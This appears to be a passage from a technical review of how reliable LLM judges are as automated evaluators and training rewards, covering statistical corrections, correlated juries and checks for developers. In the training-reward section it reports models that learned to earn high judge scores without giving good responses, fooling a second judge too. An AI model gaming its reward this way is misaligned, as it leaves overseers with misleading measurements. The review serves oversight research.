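Zhu demonstrated the problem using 210 short answers to science questions, built so that the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against a list of ten elements and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no data, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors would have looked just as unreliable.

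The near match was partly luck. The judge got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, and independent errors at its measured rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the errors clustered within answers, which made the verdicts look more consistent and raised KR-20 back up.

In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in the number of elements they contained. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also differed more, KR-20 barely changed, at 0.451 and 0.457.

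Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, which KR-20 couldn't show. A developer could act on this finding, for instance by rewriting the five checklist lines that produced 25 of the 85 errors.

Zhu acknowledges that varying the prompt, as Choi and colleagues did, provides information about the judge, but objects to comparing the resulting ratio with a fixed standard. All seven models had their lowest or near-lowest reliability, 0.34 to 0.53, on the yes-or-no criterion of whether a dialogue reply was understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even a perfect judge would have given almost the same verdict every time, leaving little information for estimating θ. The number of categories also matters. Reliability on three other dialogue criteria was between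 0.57 and 0.87 with three-point scales and between 0.90 and 0.95 with five-point scales.

### From human raters to LLM judges

Searches found no published response tree or nominal response-style model fitted to LLM judges. The studies by Ahn and by Choi and colleagues come closest, but the thresholds in their models can change with every criterion, so neither study tests for a general style. The Rasch models that Cong and colleagues and Katoch and colleagues fitted to LLM judges have shared thresholds. Okada and colleagues fitted a graded response model to language models' answers to questionnaires, not to their ratings as judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates each judge's discrimination and its lean towards one of two candidates, but the judges choose between two texts, so they have no end categories to avoid.

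A newer model for human raters combines several of these features. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, extend the Rasch model to:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = φ(θ − β − γₖ − τₖ − η − ε)

- φ is the discrimination, which depends on both the rater and the criterion.
- β is the rater's severity on this criterion.
- γₖ and τₖ are the thresholds of the criterion and of the rater.
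- η is the rater's bias for or against this particular subject. The less it varies, the more consistent the rater.
- ε is how hard this criterion is for this subject, whoever the rater is.

A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has widely spaced values of τₖ. The dynamic version also lets a rating depend on the quality of the previous subject and lets discrimination change over the session, as it might when a rater gets tired. Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to smell tests and assessments of clinical performance, not to LLM judges. An LLM judge that rates each text in a separate call has no previous subject, so the dynamic terms would matter only if it rated several texts in one conversation.

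Each LLM judge can rate thousands of texts on every criterion, so these models can estimate its thresholds precisely. But a panel usually contains few judges, and they are not a random sample from any population. When there are only about five raters, Mignemi and colleagues recommend estimating each rater separately instead of inferring what raters in general are like. A developer should do the same, and estimate the thresholds again after a model update.

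Averaging repeated ratings by one judge reduces only the random part of its error, so repeats add less information than they seem to. If the errors in n repeats have a correlation of r, the repeats carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.9, ten repeats are equivalent to 1.1 independent ratings, and a model that treats them as independent gives standard errors about three times too small. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that, at a moderately random setting, at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same text.

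The same problem affects the reliability figures from Choi and colleagues. Their four prompts were nearly identical and the judges ran at the least random setting, so a judge could misread a text the same way all four times. This agreement would raise the statistical model's estimate of how precisely θ was measured.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) examines whether a judge's errors correlate with those of the reference raters. If everyone uses a short rating scale, the correlation can't be determined from the data, even with more raters, because each added rater brings another unknown scale. In the paper's model, the correlation can be estimated when each text has at least three finely graded reference scores.

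Response-style models use one ψ for all items. This assumption of a constant style is the most doubtful part of applying them to language model judges, because the judges in Sunkavalli's audit compressed the scale on some sets of essays and not on others. A developer can test the assumption by estimating ψ on some tasks and checking whether it predicts the share of 1s and 5s on others. If it doesn't, separate thresholds for each task describe the judge better than a response style does.

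## Correcting judges for automated oversight

Developers use judges to estimate how often a system fails, to decide whether a particular output is acceptable, and to supply the reward in training. Most corrections for response style adjust an average or a whole set of scores. This can be enough to estimate a failure rate, but it helps less with judging a single output, and training can make the correction outdated.

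### Correcting a pass rate

If a share g of a system's outputs is good, the judge's pass rate consists of the good outputs it accepts and the bad ones it accepts by mistake:

pass rate = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for g gives:

g = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

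Suppose a judge passes 94% of a chatbot's answers and has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, close to the figures Jain and colleagues found. The corrected share of good answers is 0.19/0.21, or 90.5%.

The formula uses only how often the judge accepts bad answers, so it corrects for yes-bias, leniency and missed errors without separating them. Reversing the question would remove only the yes-bias. But the formula requires people to label a set of answers so that the developer can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

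Those measurements need to be precise. The judge accepts 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, so its pass rate moves by only 21 points between a chatbot that is always right and one that is always wrong. Statisticians call this range Youden's J. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the pass rate by almost five, and errors in the other two inputs matter too:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share of good answers |
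|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25% | 90.5% |
| 96% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 96% | 30% | 92.3% |
| 94% | 25% | 100% |
| 98% | 25% | 82.6% |

A two-point change in sensitivity affects the result more than a five-point change in specificity, because most of the answers are good. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same pattern for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. When failures are rare, a wrong figure for how often the judge rejects good outputs distorts the result most.

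Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad labeled answers, and an unlimited number of judged ones, the standard error in this example is 8.7 percentage points. If the developer instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 random answers, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone, according to a condition given by Lee and colleagues. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough to meet it, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. The correction is therefore most attractive when a developer can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for many evaluations.

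### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the error rates. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average on the rest:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabeled outputs − (judge's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 94% of the unlabeled answers. In a random sample of 200, it passes 94.5% and people pass 91%. The judge's pass rate is 3.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the unlabeled answers is 90.5%.

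A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ(judge's pass rate on unlabeled outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this formula equals the first one, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge's output. The developer chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.3 in the example and gives an estimate of about 90.8%.

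The table compares the methods for the example judge and for a much better one, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes 200 random human labels, unlimited judge verdicts and a true share of 90.5%.

| Method | Standard error, sensitivity 96% and specificity 25% | Standard error, sensitivity 95% and specificity 90% |
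|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Tuned version | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.7 points | 1.9 points |

However many answers the first judge grades, its verdicts add only about as much as 14 more human labels would add to the 200.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned version, 0.35 to 0.44 with the untuned one and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval 0.76 wide covers most of the possible range, so it is little help in determining which model people prefer. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would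 give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, narrower than with any of the three methods, so these judges don't seem to have helped.

Prediction-powered inference requires a labeled sample that resembles the outputs under evaluation. Suppose the developer reuses an old labeled set in which half the answers are bad. The example judge passes 85.5% of that set and people pass 50%, so the judge's pass rate seems 35.5 points too high. Subtracting this from the new pass rate of 94% gives 58.5%, when the true share of good answers is 90.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works, because the share of bad answers in the labeled set doesn't change the judge's sensitivity or specificity. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when this share differed between the labeled set and the new outputs.

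Shen and colleagues try to make better use of a small number of labels by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They keep each error rate within a range that is plausible given the labeled outputs. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned method and similar ones. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

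### Reusing error rates for a new model

A judge's error rates may differ between the models it evaluates, even if the models give the same share of good answers. Fiedler (2026) tested this on biology and math exam questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When the Rogan–Gladen correction used one set of error rates for both models, it put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with Mistral Large as the judge and by 22 points with Gemma 4 as the judge. Both estimates favored the wrong model, and their 95% intervals excluded zero. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones.

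Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, also with separate labels, gave the correct direction but estimated the difference at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing error rates, but this check can miss a problem. In math, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Qwen 6 to 9 points ahead when the two models were almost equally accurate.

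Jain and colleagues report a more favorable case. They apply the pass-rate equation to every pairing of 14 judges with 14 models that wrote feedback on students' programs. This gives 196 pass rates for 42 unknowns, namely the share of valid feedback from each model and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. They then use regression to find values that reproduce the pass rates and stay close to the known values for any models whose feedback people have labeled.

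Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model's feedback were enough to match the minority veto, and labels for five reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. But people had labeled only six models' feedback, so using five left one model to test, and the 1.2 is the error on that model averaged over the six ways of choosing it. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average, because five of the six had true shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. The regression improves on this guess by 1.1 points, which is much less than the drop from 15.8 to 1.2. It also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, and Fiedler's biology results show what can happen when they aren't.

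Replacing the judge takes less work than adding a model to evaluate, because the developer can measure the new judge's error rates on outputs that people have already labeled. Skipping this step is risky because a newer judge may not be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared judges with the next larger or newer model in their family, in 18 tests across three datasets. After a correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy changed significantly in only two tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No judge was the most accurate on all three datasets.

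### Deciding single cases

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are bad. A judge catches 25% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It therefore flags 25 bad outputs and 495 good ones, or 5.2% of the total. The Rogan–Gladen correction, written for flags instead of passes, recovers the true rate:

(0.052 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.01

Yet 75 bad outputs remain among the 9,480 that the judge accepted, and the correction can't identify them. The estimated rate of bad outputs is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the developer thought the latter was 4.8% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 2.0%.

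Removing a lean towards acceptance would make the judge flag more outputs, but it wouldn't make the judge better at telling good from bad. In the signal detection model, this judge has a d′ of about 0.97. The table shows the effect of lowering its criterion while d′ stays the same.

| Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Outputs for people to read |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 100 | 495 | 520 |
| 50 of 100 | about 1,640 | about 1,690 |
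| 75 of 100 | about 3,800 | about 3,870 |

Catching 75 bad outputs this way requires reading more than a third of all outputs. That could be worthwhile if a missed failure would be very harmful, but response-style corrections can't determine how much to read. They improve individual verdicts only when the bias varies from case to case. For example, running a comparison in both orders can expose verdicts that depend on position.

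### A gate that flagged nothing

A correction also needs some signal to work on. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate was supposed to stop faulty versions of the agent. In 100 simulated conversations, a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects, and the gate flagged none of them.

Correcting the gate's flag rate could not have recovered those defects. A gate that flags nothing catches 0% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 0% of good ones, so the formula becomes 0/0. With tuned prediction-powered inference, λ would be zero and the estimate would come entirely from the human labels.

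The cause was the design of the rubric and the gate, not a response style. The judge's notes described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had scores for intent, brand voice and personalization but none for such faults, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate also didn't use the scores. It was triggered only when the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a fixed test.

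Nobody checked whether each of the 114 notes was right, so the notes don't show how many defects the judge would have caught with a better rubric and a working connection. Human review was imperfect too. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. A correction that treats one reviewer's labels as the truth will underestimate the number of defects.

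### Correlated juries

Judges tend to miss the same outputs, so adding judges finds fewer of the 75 missed outputs than it would if their errors were independent. If four judges each caught 25% of bad outputs independently, together they would catch 68%. Jain and colleagues found that a quarter of the bad feedback got past all 14 judges.

The formula for repeated ratings by one judge, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), also works for a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. Three studies from 2026 give similar results:

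| Study | Judges | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |

In the first study, the average correlation was 0.39, so even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that every judge got wrong would have been less than one. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent.

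Panels can still help, and the one in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But judges from different families still make correlated errors, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that repeated votes by the same judge on LLMBar had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes and 0.8 when they used the measured correlation. A developer can therefore work out from a small labeled set whether a larger jury is worth paying for.

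### Scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. GRPO, a common method, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If the judge adds a constant bias b to every score, the bias cancels:

(rᵢ + b) − average of (r + b) = rᵢ − average of r

Here rᵢ is the score that response i would get without the bias. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels a uniform stretching of the scale. In those versions, a vignette correction that only shifts or stretches scores would make no difference to training.

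Leniency can still do harm at the top of the scale. Suppose four responses deserve a 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge adds a point to each but can't go above 5. The scores become 3, 4, 5 and 5, so training no longer favors the best response over the second best. If every response in a group gets the same score, the group provides no learning signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of such groups to measure how useful a judge is for training. Correcting the scores afterwards can't separate tied responses. Averaging the judge's scores over several orders of the score options might separate them, and so might using the judge's probabilities for each score instead of its single choice.

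Biases that differ between responses to the same prompt are more serious. If a judge prefers long answers, training will make answers longer whether or not they are better.

Training also makes the model's outputs differ from those on which the developer measured the judge. Suppose there are two kinds of bad output, and the judge catches 50% of the first kind and 5% of the second. At the start, 90% of the bad outputs are of the first kind, so the judge's specificity, the share of bad outputs it catches, is 45.5%. Training discourages the outputs that the judge catches, until only 20% of the bad ones are of the first kind. Specificity is then 14%, although the judge still catches the same share of each kind.

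If the judge's sensitivity is 96% throughout, its pass rate rises from 91.9% to 95.0%. Correcting both figures with the original specificity gives estimates of 90% good outputs at the start and 97.6% at the end, but the true share is still 90%. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the share of bad outputs changes, but not when bad outputs become harder to detect.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed a related effect in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the scores they gave kept rising during training while the stronger judge's scores began to fall. Models trained with judges that reasoned first scored much higher with the stronger judge, even though the two types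 of judge had differed much less on a fixed test set. Agreement measured before training therefore did not predict the results of training well.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to earn high scores without giving good responses. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, also scored these responses highly, so a second judge is not a sufficient check on the first.

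In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report that a judge's calibration mostly held while they used the judge to train another model. They fitted their company's judge to 1,024 labeled answers to math problems, written by other models, so that its scores matched the probability of a correct answer. They then froze this calibration and used the judge to train a small Qwen3 model for 100 steps. Over 25,600 answers produced during training, the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074. The model's accuracy on a separate math test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards from an answer key.

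The calibration was worse on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The training was also short compared with the runs of up to 1,200 steps by Liu and colleagues. Math problems have answer keys, so the researchers could check how well the calibration held. A developer who trains on open-ended tasks needs people to supply that information.

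Not every project compares its judge's scores with human ratings. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that the judge's scores also rose on prompts held out from training, but states that it has no independent comparison of this kind. Held-out prompts can show that a model hasn't just memorized its training prompts, but not that its responses are better, because the same judge scores them.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated 150 responses without knowing which of 11 models or which training step had produced them. The judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. The study therefore uses the judge to measure changes in harm during training, not absolute levels. This is reasonable if the judge's offset stays constant, which a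 developer can test by comparing its ratings with human ratings separately at early and late steps.

### Checks in order of cost

A developer can start with checks that need no human labels and stop early if one of them fails.

1. Read the logs. Count missing and unreadable verdicts and find out how the software handles them. In a debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A, and without the original responses nobody could tell how much this affected the results. Then submit a few outputs with obvious defects and confirm that the gate stops them.
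2. Repeat a few hundred judgments, first unchanged and then with the answers swapped, the score options reordered or the question reversed. This costs only computing time and measures the biases that come from the format.
3. Run the judge on a fixed, private set of texts that people have already scored. Do it again after every change to the judge, the prompt or the rubric.
4. Have people label a few hundred random outputs from the system under evaluation. Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and estimate the failure rate with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The same labels show how strongly the errors of different judges correlate, so collect them before paying for a large panel.
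5. Before comparing two models, label a separate sample from each. If J is low or differs between them, make a weaker claim or rely on the human labels alone.
6. During training, label fresh outputs at regular intervals. If the judge's scores rise and people's don't, stop using the judge as the reward until it has been fixed.
7. Where a single failure would be serious, have people read every output, including those the judge accepted. Elsewhere, they can read the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest.
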